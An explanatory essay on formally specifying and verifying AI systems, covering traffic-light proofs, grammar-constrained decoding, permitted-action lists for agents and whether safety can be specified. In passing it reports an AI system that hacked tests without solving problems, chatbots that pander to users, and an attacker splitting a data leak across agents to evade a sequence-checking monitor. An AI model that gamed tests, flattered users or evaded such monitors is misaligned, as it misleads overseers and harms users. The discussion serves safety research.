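# Specifying AI systems so that their behaviour can be verified: lists of permitted behaviours and the limits of formal guarantees

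## What it means to specify a system's behaviour and verify it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system never does anything outside a precise description of what it may do. Chip designers use it routinely, as do some makers of aircraft controllers and medical devices. One line of AI safety research aims to build AI systems whose possible behaviours people can list or bound in advance, and to prove that the systems stay within those bounds.

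The basic vocabulary is a little set theory. A *behaviour* is what a system does: one output for one input or, for a system that keeps running, the whole sequence of its states or actions over time. Collect every behaviour the system could have, under every input it might meet, into a set B. Collect every behaviour that its designers are willing to accept into a set S. The set S is the *specification*, and *verification* means showing that

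B ⊆ S,

in other words that every possible behaviour is also a permitted one. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put the idea in nearly this form. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such sequences. The property holds if it contains every sequence the program can produce.

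The definition does not require S to be sensible. Checking whether S expresses what people want is a separate task, which engineers call *validation*. Even a system that meets a well-chosen S may leave the world no safer if the danger comes from something S does not cover.

### A traffic-light controller, checked in full

Two one-way streets, Main and Side, cross at a junction. Each has a light that shows red, yellow or green, which makes nine combinations. The controller uses four of them as its states: Main-go (Main green, Side red), Main-slow (Main yellow, Side red), Side-go (Main red, Side green) and Side-slow (Main red, Side yellow). It starts in Main-go. At each tick of a clock it moves to the next state, except that in Main-go and Side-go it may also wait while traffic keeps coming. The two lights must never both be green. The controller has six transitions, so a person can check them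 all.

| Transition | Lights before (Main, Side) | Lights after (Main, Side) | Both green? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-go → Main-go | green, red | green, red | no |
| Main-go → Main-slow | green, red | yellow, red | no |
| Main-slow → Side-go | yellow, red | red, green | no |
| Side-go → Side-go | red, green | red, green | no |
| Side-go → Side-slow | red, green | red, yellow | no |
| Side-slow → Main-go | red, yellow | green, red | no |

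The starting state obeys the rule. Every transition from one of the four states leads back to one of the four, and none of these states shows two greens. So if the controller obeys the rule after *n* ticks, it also does so after *n* + 1, and by induction it always does. This is a complete proof that B ⊆ S, even though B is infinite.

Testing the same controller exhaustively from outside is impractical, because it may wait in either "go" state and so can run through 100 ticks in about 9 × 10²⁰ different ways. A tester who watched a billion of these runs every second would need more than 29,000 years, and would still not have tested tick 101. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the example of a real circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken over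 10,000 years. He concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The blog post *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that tests do amount to a proof when the inputs are few enough to try every one. Otherwise, Dijkstra argued, a proof of correctness has to use the mechanism's internal structure, as the table above does, rather than treat it as a black box.

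The junction may still be dangerous even though the proof is correct. The rule would allow Main to show yellow while Side shows green, so the class notes in Brown University's *CS195Y Lecture 23* (2017) tighten it to require that at least one light is always red. The controller passes that version too. But Side turns green at the same tick that Main turns red, when a car that entered on a late yellow is still in the crossing. Checking the controller against the rule cannot reveal this danger, because the rule covers only the lights. The remedy is to specify a pause in which both lights are red.

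The proof also depends on things outside the table, such as drivers stopping at red and the cabinet on the street corner actually carrying out these six transitions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, says that any proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal object and the deployed system. It treats these as conditions that give a proof its meaning rather than as defects, which seems right provided that anyone relying on the proof knows what they are. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says more bluntly that the guarantees are only as good as the model.

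### Nothing bad, and something good

A controller that showed red to both streets for ever would satisfy the rule, and it is easy to build one by mistake. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) describes two lights that each wait for a signal from the other before changing. If both start on red, neither ever changes. So designers also want to require that each street eventually gets a green light.

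That demand differs in kind from the rule about two greens. Alpern and Schneider call a requirement that some bad thing never happens a *safety property*, a narrower meaning of "safety" than the everyday one. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. A *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually happens. No finite stretch of a run can break it, since the good thing may still come, so a counterexample has to be infinite. In a system with finitely many states, the counterexample takes the form of a loop, as Brown University's *Traffic Lights in Forge* explains. The controller above has such a loop, because it can stay in Main-go for ever while the drivers on Side wait at red.

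Removing the two waiting transitions cures the fault, because the number of ticks until Side gets its green then falls at every tick and cannot fall below zero. The number is three from Side-slow, two from Main-go and one from Main-slow. Alpern and Schneider pair safety properties with proofs that a condition never changes, and liveness properties with proofs that a quantity keeps shrinking. They also prove that every property in their sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A proof about what an AI system never does is no evidence that the system is useful, since a chatbot that never replied would meet any specification of what it must not write.

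Some requirements apply to the set B as a whole and cannot be written as B ⊆ S. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a service whose average response time over all its runs must stay below one second. A single slow run does not by itself violate this requirement. Secrecy also depends on more than one run, because whether a run leaks a secret depends on what the system would have done had the secret been different. Removing behaviours from a system that satisfies B ⊆ S never violates that condition, but it can violate secrecy. For example, a program that may print 0, 1 or a secret bit has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is. If the options of printing 0 and 1 are removed, the program always prints the secret.

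Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, counts robustness among these requirements because it involves comparing what a system does with and without a disturbance. For neural networks, researchers often use a simpler version, an ordinary specification in which they fix one input and its right answer beforehand and require that answer for every nearby input.

### Verifiers, sound and complete

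For anything larger than a toy example, a program called a verifier does the checking. It usually takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and outputs yes or no (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). If the property doesn't hold, the verifier typically also supplies a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property. Some verifiers supply a certificate that others can check when the property does hold.

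A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. Suppose a verifier simplifies the traffic problem by recording separately which colours each light can show. It finds that Main can be green and that Side can be green, but it doesn't record which colours occur together, so it cannot rule out both being green at once. It has to answer "unknown", even though the table answers the question in six lines. This verifier is incomplete, but it is still sound because it in effect replaces B with a larger set (all nine colour combinations), and any property that holds throughout the larger set also holds throughout B.

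Testing errs in the opposite direction because it covers only a small part of B. Any violation it finds is real, but passing every test proves nothing about the untested behaviours. A tool that reported "proved" after a thousand passed tests would therefore be unsound.

A verifier must be sound to give a guarantee, but an incomplete one can still be useless in practice. Seshia and colleagues consider a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. If the model of the environment lets other road users do anything, the verifier will report so many impossible accidents that nobody can use its output.

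### Neural networks and language models

A *neural network* is a function made of simple arithmetic. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own *weights*, adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and applies a fixed function to *z*. A common choice is the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), max(0, *z*), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer of ReLU units with input *x* computes max(0, W*x* + *c*), where W is the table of weights and *c* is the list of constants. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces the network's output, such as one score for "pedestrian" and another for "lamp post".

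A single unit can be readable. Let *m* be 1 when Main's light is green and 0 otherwise, and define *s* the same way for Side. Then max(0, *m* + *s* − 1) equals 1 when both lights are green and 0 in every other case. Anyone can see that this unit detects the forbidden state, because someone chose its numbers for that purpose.

A training procedure, not a person, chooses the weights of a trained network. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the outputs on a large set of examples move closer to the desired ones. The result is a very long list of numbers, with no names, comments or division into parts that each do one job. While a line of the traffic-light table concerns one situation, a weight may take part in computing nearly every output, and its effect depends on all the other weights. Each ReLU unit is either off (its total is negative) or on, and the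 network follows a different linear formula for each pattern of offs and ons. With 300 units there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The developer of a network has its entire structure on disk, which is what Dijkstra said a proof would need, so secrecy is not the difficulty. Seshia and colleagues contrast networks with the traditional case of a C program or a circuit diagram, where modelling mainly means leaving out irrelevant detail. They found it challenging to model even a network with thousands of parameters whose training had stopped, and the largest networks now have many billions. Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what the internal parts of networks do, but Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that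 it is unclear how much practical value their techniques add over simpler ones. A proof does not strictly need that understanding, because the weights completely determine the network's outputs and a verifier only has to show that those outputs stay within certain limits.

A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text, split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is finished. One behaviour is a whole reply or, where other software turns parts of the text into commands, a whole series of actions.

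The standard formula for token probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability. Unless the surrounding program discards unlikely tokens, B therefore contains every text that fits the length limit, including the forbidden ones, and B ⊆ S is false whatever the model's weights are. One can still try to bound the probability of a forbidden reply, or have another component intercept it.

### Where the aim came from

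Researchers wanted to bound what AI systems might do before today's language models existed. In 2008–09, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the field's long-term future was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion" but saw value in research on "verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quotes that passage. The paper grew out of a 2015 conference and became the basis of an open letter with over 8,000 signatures.

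Russell and colleagues sorted the ways an AI system can fail into four areas of research: verification, validity, security against manipulation, and continued human control. The first two have shaped the discussion since. Verification addresses the question "Did I build the system right?", and validity (validation, in the terms used above) addresses "Did I build the right system?" A theorem about an AI agent, they wrote, shows that the behaviour satisfies certain requirements if the environment satisfies certain assumptions. A verified agent can therefore still behave badly if the assumptions are false in the real world or the requirements are wrong. In an example they take from a textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and which can empty its container, dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again and again. The requirement should have been a clean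 floor. No proof can rule out such errors in general, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition to check a specification against.

A longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, sets out the hope that theory might one day show rigorously that a system cannot take certain kinds of action. It also acknowledges that good engineering standards might turn out to be the best route to confidence in large AI systems, and that formal verification might be prohibitively expensive for the teams closest to building superintelligence.

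Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry turned the aim into a technical programme, which they named "verified AI". They wrote the first version in July 2016 for a workshop on AI safety and control, and set out five challenges, each with a principle for meeting it. Two of the principles concern how to state the theorem to be proved. Nobody can formally define recognising a pedestrian, so they propose leaving the recognition module without an exact specification and instead requiring the whole car to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. Since nobody can model a city street completely, the designers should also work out which assumptions about the street are enough to guarantee that distance, and have the car check that those assumptions hold as it drives.

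They ask for simplified models of learned components that verifiers can handle, and for explanations to accompany the components' predictions. To address the shortage of suitable tools, they propose randomised and quantitative methods, which can give probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. The last principle is to build systems correctly from the start, by deriving the learned parts from the specification and combining proofs at design time with checks during operation.

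In the car example, a minimum distance is easy to specify and worth guaranteeing, but it covers only one of many dangers, and the guarantee no longer holds whenever a monitored assumption fails. Later proposals, including the "guaranteed safe AI" framework of 2024, also use a specification, a model of the surroundings and a verifier. Ten years after the first version, Casper and colleagues still judge that such techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The formal proofs they discuss apply to the code that AI writes and the software that surrounds or contains the AI.

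## Lists of permitted behaviours and what they can contain

The four states of the traffic-light controller make up a *permitted list*, a specification that forbids everything it does not name or describe. A *prohibited list* allows everything it does not name or describe. The rule that the lights must never both be green is a prohibited list with one entry. The two kinds of list are interchangeable when everyone agrees on which cases are possible, because permitting four of the nine colour combinations is the same as prohibiting the other five. They differ when a case arises that nobody thought of, because only a prohibited list would allow it.

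Suppose the city fits new lamps that can also flash yellow. The item-by-item list of four combinations forbids flashing, because no entry includes it. The prohibited list allows both streets to flash yellow at once, although nobody has judged that safe. Designers can also write a permitted list as a rule, such as the stricter requirement that at least one light is always red. A rule applies to every case, foreseen or not, but depends only on the features named in it. This rule forbids flashing yellow on both streets at once but allows it on Side while Main is red. That may well be right, but nobody has considered it, whereas somebody has looked at every entry of an item-by-item list.

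### Which way a mistake falls

Security engineers have long preferred to list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. Massacci quotes the classic 1975 argument for this in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*. When a mechanism grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake in it tends to refuse something legitimate, and people soon notice. A mistake in a mechanism that works by exclusion tends to allow something that should be refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

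Massacci objects that refusal is reliably safe only when the system's job is to provide information, since a refused user then still has what they had before. When software controls a machine, a refused command leaves the machine doing whatever it was already doing. In 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 Max tried to override anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings. In Massacci's account, the software denied them control nine seconds later and put the aircraft into its fatal dive. Whoever writes a permitted list for a physical system therefore has to treat doing nothing as an action, and make sure the list permits at least one safe action in every situation the system can reach.

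Lists of prohibited behaviours remain attractive for systems that do too many useful things to name. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes "red lines" for AI systems, such as copying themselves without authorisation, breaking into computers or helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. It does not intend these lines to cover all undesirable behaviour, so a system that never crosses them could still do a great deal of harm. Nobody can prohibit text one string at a time either, because an instruction of twenty words, each with three interchangeable wordings, has about 3.5 billion versions.

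### Why nobody can write the list out

A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens and writes answers of 1,000 tokens has (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ were acceptable, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ acceptable answers, far too many to list.

A short list of permitted actions is easy to review, but the sequences it allows can be too numerous to check. Suppose an agent, meaning a model whose outputs other software carries out, has 20 permitted actions. A person can review those in an afternoon, and all 400 ordered pairs in a few weeks. But over 30 steps the agent can produce 20³⁰ sequences, about 10³⁹. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need more than two trillion times the age of the universe. This count also assumes that the actions have no adjustable parts. If "send a message" includes free text,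 that action alone has as many versions as there are possible answers, 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

Item-by-item lists therefore suit agents with a few fixed actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), a guide to protecting agents from instructions hidden in the text they read, calls this design the action-selector pattern. The model only translates a request into one of several predefined operations, as a customer-service chatbot might. Some operations can be templates, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in, but then a rule has to specify what may go in them.

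A rule can describe an infinite set in a few lines. It can be written as an *automaton*, a set of states and transitions like the traffic-light controller, which accepts the sequences that follow its transitions. It can also be written as a *grammar*, a set of instructions for building strings from smaller parts. Grammars can describe nesting of any depth, such as matched brackets, which an automaton with finitely many states cannot. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a grammar with two definitions. A number is one or more digits, and an expression is either a number or an expression followed by "+" and a number. These generate every sum of whole numbers. A *logical formula* can add conditions on what the string means, such as that every number is odd and the total is even.

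There are also far more sets of answers than rules to describe them. There are 2 to the power 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different sets of 1,000-token answers, but only about 10 to the power 5 million rules that are a million tokens long, so almost all of these sets have no rule that anyone could write down. The sets people care about are not random, so this doesn't prove that they lack rules. But a usable rule exists only where the acceptable answers share some regularity.

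### Holding a language model to a grammar

*Grammar-constrained decoding* stops a language model from producing forbidden text by setting some of its token probabilities, which are otherwise never zero, to exactly zero. Developers use it mainly to make models write JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields. A *schema* states which fields a JSON object must have and what type of value goes in each. The procedure repeats four steps for every token:

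1. A parser, which is a program that matches text against a grammar, reads what the model has written so far and keeps track of its position in the grammar.
2. A checker goes through the vocabulary and blocks ("masks") every token after which no continuation could produce a valid string. It allows the token that ends the reply only if the text is already valid.
3. The program divides the probabilities of the remaining tokens by their total, so that they add up to one again.
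4. It samples a token from these new probabilities and appends it to the text.

According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), building the checker is most of the engineering difficulty, because a model's tokens do not match the symbols of the grammar. One token may hold a quotation mark, a bracket and a comma, and another only half of a number. The method also needs the model's probabilities at each step, so *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out using it with hosted services such as OpenAI's, which did not reveal them. OpenAI and others have since built the method into their own products.

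The proof of the guarantee is by induction, as it was for the traffic lights. After each step, the text can still be completed in a way the grammar allows, and the reply can end only when the text is complete, so every finished reply follows the grammar. The proof assumes that the parser and checker are correct, but it doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds for a model of any size.

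This guarantee covers only finished replies. The grammar of sums always allows another "+" and another number, so a model could follow it for ever. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, study how common decoding methods can leave a model generating endlessly, and construct a model that provably stops. In practice a length limit cuts the reply off, often in the middle of a JSON object, which leaves invalid output. Termination is a liveness property, meaning that something must eventually happen. Basin and colleagues (2012) cite an earlier result that monitoring a system as it runs can enforce only safety properties, which require that something never happens. A designer can avoid the problem by capping the length of every field so that no valid string has more than N tokens, because the reply then has to end within N tokens.

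Nagy and colleagues extend the method to rules about meaning. In their example, a model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and has so far written "1+2". Their tool blocks a second "+", which would leave the even number 2 in the sum, but allows another "2", because the text can still become "1+221". They also use the tool to restrict models to programs without type errors in a subset of the programming language TypeScript. Even when a finished program is easy to check, in general no algorithm can decide for every partial program whether it can still be completed correctly. The tool therefore uses approximations that its users supply.

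### Valid answers that are wrong

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks. With constraints, every output fitted the schema, compared with 78.6% to 100% without them, depending on the model. Outputs that fitted the schema could still have the wrong content. One task needed a web search and an email, but the smallest model produced only the search, which the schema allowed because it required at least one operation. Another model produced both and received full marks, although its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

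Larger models also make far more mistakes in content than in form. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from documents into JSON. Nearly all the outputs fitted the schema, but on ordinary text the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right. Their scoring is strict ("United States" is wrong if the expected answer is "American"), and they switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the models can probably do better.

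Masking can also change which answer a model gives. For example, a model might control two doors under a grammar that permits only "wait", "open A" and "open B". For the first token, the model assigns a probability of 30% to "open", 10% to "wait" and 60% to words that would begin other replies. After "open", it assigns 2% to "A", 8% to "B" and 90% to other words.

| Reply | Model without a mask | Model with a mask | Without a mask, discarding invalid replies |
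|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 10% | 25% | 77% |
| open A | 0.6% | 15% | 5% |
| open B | 2.4% | 60% | 18% |
| anything else | 87% | 0% | 0% |

With the mask, the model usually opens door B, but it would usually have waited if the program had let it write freely and kept only the valid replies. The results differ because the mask rescales probabilities one step at a time, without adjusting for the fact that "open" was mostly the start of a reply the grammar forbids. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that instead approximate the distribution in the last column, since sampling from it exactly is intractable in general.

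Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, nevertheless prove that masking cannot hurt in one respect. A permitted reply *y* that had probability P(*y*) without the mask has probability

P(*y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

with it, where Z_t is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step *t*. No Z is greater than one, so if the right answer is on the list, masking never makes it less likely, as long as the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same.

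The mask also makes every permitted wrong answer at least as likely as before, by the same formula. If waiting is the right action in the door example, the mask raises accuracy from 10% to 25%, but it also raises the chance of wrongly opening a door from 3% to 75%. An invalid reply would have opened no door. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of safety where other software acts on the output, and the share of outputs that are valid but wrong is a better one. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured that share for three small models and found that it was 49.5% when the prompt only requested JSON and 88.9% when a mask enforced it.

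Experiments disagree about how masking affects accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested six open models with four formats and found that requesting a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and that enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the format was only requested. Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and unmasked decoding with the same prompt and format, and found that masking was as accurate or better. It helped most when the list reflected something known about the question, such as that the answer must have exactly four letters. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that requesting a format reduced accuracy only slightly, while enforcing it reduced accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points on three models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one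 model's accuracy from 0% to 75% and lowered that of another, with 405 billion parameters, from 92.5% to 35.0%. These results suggest that averages are a poor guide to any particular model, so developers need to measure the effect on their own.

The most striking loss of accuracy is in Ray's test of a small model that books meetings. The share of correct bookings fell from 91.5% without a mask to 48.0% with one, although every output fitted the schema in both set-ups. In one case the model booked 180 minutes when the request was for 30. Masking should not change text that is already permitted, so something else probably differed between the set-ups, such as the prompt, or the order and spacing of fields that the mask allowed.

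Ray and Lee and colleagues recommend the same remedy, which is to let the model reason freely first and to apply the constraint only when it writes the final answer. The list of permitted behaviours then covers only the final answer, and the software that acts on the output has to ignore everything before it.

### The right action in the wrong situation

A collision-avoidance system might have five advisories: no turn, gentle left, sharp left, gentle right and sharp right. This list is short and complete, and a grammar can enforce it perfectly, but it still permits the system to steer towards the other aircraft. None of the five can be removed, because each is right in some situation.

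The list therefore has to contain pairs of a situation and an advisory. If the system takes five measurements and each can have 1,000 values, there are 10¹⁵ situations and 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so the designers again need a rule, such as "never turn left when the other aircraft is close on the left". Researchers have proved that small neural networks built for the purpose satisfy rules of this type.

Such a rule refers to what the instruments report, which may differ from the actual situation. Lowering the nose is the correct response to a stall, and the software on the Ethiopian aircraft would have satisfied a rule requiring this whenever the instruments indicate a stall. In the meeting example, the situation is the user's request, which is free text. "The duration must match the request" is easy to state, but to check it a program has to understand the request, which is the task the model has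 just got wrong.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An office assistant needs to read files and send messages, so a list of permitted actions has to include both. Reading a private file does no damage while the contents stay inside the system, but the assistant can then leak them by sending a message. A list of single actions cannot exclude this leak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the same point about misuse in general, noting that some harmful tasks break down into subtasks that are each benign.

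A rule about sequences can forbid an agent from sending messages after it has read a private file. An automaton with two states is enough to express this rule. It starts in "clean", moves permanently to "has read" when the agent reads a private file, and permits sending only in "clean". If one of the agent's 20 actions reads private files and another sends messages, the rule permits 55% of the 10³⁹ possible sequences of 30 steps and forbids the other 5 × 10³⁸ or so, without anyone having to list them.

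The rule is too strict, because it stops the assistant from checking a diary and then emailing a colleague about a free afternoon. It is also too loose, because the other 18 actions may include one that publishes a web page or saves to a folder that outsiders can open. An attacker can also divide the job between two agents, or between two conversations with one agent, so that the automaton permits each sequence when it checks them separately. To close these gaps, the designers would have to track where information goes rather than which actions occur. Even that would only approximate secrecy, which is not a property of single runs.

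### Lists that are too short

Designers can always make a list safer by deleting entries. A reader made a related point in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a framework for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The reader granted that taking some simple restriction to an extreme might guarantee safety, but said the system would then probably do nothing useful.

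Usefulness therefore needs its own requirement. The list must allow at least one sequence of actions that completes each task the designers want done. This is easy for a narrow job, and the customer-service chatbot with a dozen fixed operations meets the requirement. A general assistant keeps needing new actions, and each one affects the safety of all the others because it can be combined with them. Going from 20 actions to 21 more than quadruples the number of possible 30-step sequences.

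### What "exhaustive" can mean

A list can cover every permitted output form, action, sequence of actions or consequence. A grammar is enough to cover the output forms. A program can decide from the string alone whether it fits the grammar, and a mask can enforce the grammar on any model.

Covering every action requires knowing what the receiving software does with each string. A form such as "run this program" is a single entry in a grammar, but it stands for an unlimited number of actions, so a list that contains it covers every form but not every action. The designers also have to make sure that the system can act only through the list, which permission systems for AI agents try to do.

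Anyone writing a list of permitted sequences must first solve the problem for single actions, since these are sequences of length one. There are also 10³⁹ combinations instead of 20 entries, so the writer has to find a rule instead of listing each combination, and someone has to keep a record of the agent's history. If several agents can cooperate, the record has to include all of them.

Consequences depend on the world as well as on the system. Let *f*(*w*, *a*) be the outcome when the system carries out the sequence *a* in a world that starts in state *w*. Let G be the set of acceptable outcomes, and W the set of circumstances in which the system may have to work. The sequences that the designers can safely permit are then

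A = { *a* : *f*(*w*, *a*) ∈ G for every *w* in W }.

Working out A requires knowing *f*, or at least a cautious approximation of it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, which must cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. The model can omit irrelevant effects, so a rule about the distance between aircraft doesn't require a forecast of ticket prices. But each circumstance added to W can only remove sequences from A, and with enough of them A may be empty. If the collision-avoidance system had to choose its advisory without any measurements, each of the five, including "no turn", would lead to a collision in some situation, so none would be a safe default.

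## Whether what people want can be written as a specification

The set A of action sequences that designers can safely permit depends on G, the set of acceptable outcomes, and somebody has to supply G. For two traffic lights this takes one sentence. People want an assistant that gives advice or runs errands to do no harm, to be honest and to follow their intentions, and nobody has a generally accepted formula for any of these. A common objection to verified AI starts from this difficulty. It has four premises:

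1. A proof needs a formally stated property.
2. The properties that matter most, such as avoiding harm, are vague or depend on context.
3. Any formal stand-in for them therefore departs from what people mean.
4. A system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal will find and exploit the difference.

If all four hold, a system can come with a flawless proof and still do what its designers wanted to prevent.

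### How far the premises hold

A proof needs a formal property. Where nobody can define the unwanted behaviour formally, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm. This estimate is weaker than a proof and still requires some way of recognising harm.

The same paper illustrates the problem of vagueness with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a formal version of the rule needs a very detailed world model. The designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of "harm".

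A term with borderline cases can still be defined formally, as the law does by setting an age for "adult". Context is the harder problem. The usual maximum dose of the painkiller paracetamol for a healthy adult is 4 grams a day, so suppose the designers forbid the chatbot from stating any daily dose above that. The rule allows "take 1 gram every four hours", which adds up to 6 grams a day, and "up to 4 grams a day", which could injure someone with liver disease. It also blocks the useful warning "never take 5 grams a day".

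Blocking the warning makes the chatbot less useful, but only the two dangerous answers make it unsafe. Let I be the set of behaviours that people would accept if they considered each case with full information. The formal stand-in S doesn't have to equal I, and it almost never will. Verification shows that B ⊆ S, so if S ⊆ I as well, then B ⊆ I and the system does only what people would accept. The objection therefore needs a stronger third premise, that every specification loose enough to be useful permits something outside I, which is plausible for a general chatbot but false for the traffic lights.

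To illustrate the premise about searching, suppose that one in a million of the plans that satisfy S lies outside I. A system that picked permitted plans at random would pick a bad one about once in a million times. A system that looks at ten million such plans and takes the highest-scoring one has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one bad plan, and will choose it if bad plans score better, which they often do because cheating tends to be less work. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it under optimisation.

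There is good evidence that this happens in training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an AI system that wrote "let's hack" and then found programs that passed the tests without solving the problems. It also describes how chatbots trained to win users' approval learn to pander to their opinions, and links this pandering to psychosis and suicide among users. In both cases, a higher score brought the system more reward. A behaviour, by contrast, either satisfies a specification or does not. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. I think this helps less than it might seem to, because a system normally pursues some other goal within the specification, and it still has an incentive to use any gap that makes that goal easier to reach.

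 Developers who retrain a model until it passes the check also turn the check into a training target.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples below apply their scale to a self-driving car.

| Level | What serves as the specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The developer trains the car on recorded drives and states no rule |
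| 1 | The verdicts of a pool of human judges | People watch recordings and mark the dangerous drives |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | A language model reads "drive considerately" and rates each drive |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express | Stay under the speed limit and a metre away from every object |
| 4 | A logical formula that calls neural networks for some concepts | Stay two metres away from anything a trained classifier labels "pedestrian" |
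| 5 | A formal specification that AI builds from parts, all audited by humans | AI turns the traffic laws into 3,000 small formulas, and people check each one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, which take great effort | Experts formalise the traffic laws and every way of injuring someone |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | The formula also settles whether the trip is worth making |

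Engineers routinely work at level 3 when they specify aircraft controllers, collision avoidance for robots or software for medical devices. Level 7 would be the safest, but nobody knows how to write it. The scale combines how formal a specification is with how much it covers, and a specification can be high on one and low on the other. A speed limit is far easier to check than "drive considerately", but it leaves out most of considerate driving. At level 5, auditing every part doesn't check how the parts combine, and 3,000 formulas form about 4.5 million pairs that might conflict.

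### Three positions on whether safety can be specified

*High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out three possibilities. Safety may be formally specifiable, meaning that someone can write it down in a form a computer can work with. It may be only informally specifiable, meaning that philosophers or mathematicians can state it but cannot make the statement computable. Or nobody may ever manage to specify it. The post is fairly pessimistic about the value of formal verification for AI safety because the method applies only in the first case, which hardly anyone seemed to expect to hold.

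*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a framework that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, shows what an informal specification can look like. It treats the relation between a person and an AI system as a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI system therefore has to learn the reward by watching, asking and accepting correction. Within the game, "beneficial to the person" has an exact meaning. To apply that meaning to a real assistant, the designers also need a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

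Behaviour often doesn't determine preferences, even with unlimited data. Someone who chooses tea over coffee every morning may prefer it slightly or strongly, and observing more mornings won't show which. An assistant needs to know how strong the preference is to decide whether to pay for a taxi to fetch some tea. Conclusions about preferences also depend on modelling assumptions. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes may want to smoke or may be failing to stop, and an algorithm that assumes people always choose what they want will draw the wrong conclusion in the second case.

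The best argument that nobody can specify safety is that there may be no fixed set of preferences to specify. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that people's preferences can be malleable, incomplete or formed along the way, and that there is no settled way for methods that infer a user's goals to handle this. People also disagree about how AI systems should behave, which it calls a fundamentally unsolvable problem. It recommends procedures that people accept as fair, such as voting, and warns that technical work on balancing viewpoints can distract from questions of power. A vote can settle which specification to use, but the chosen specification may still be vague.

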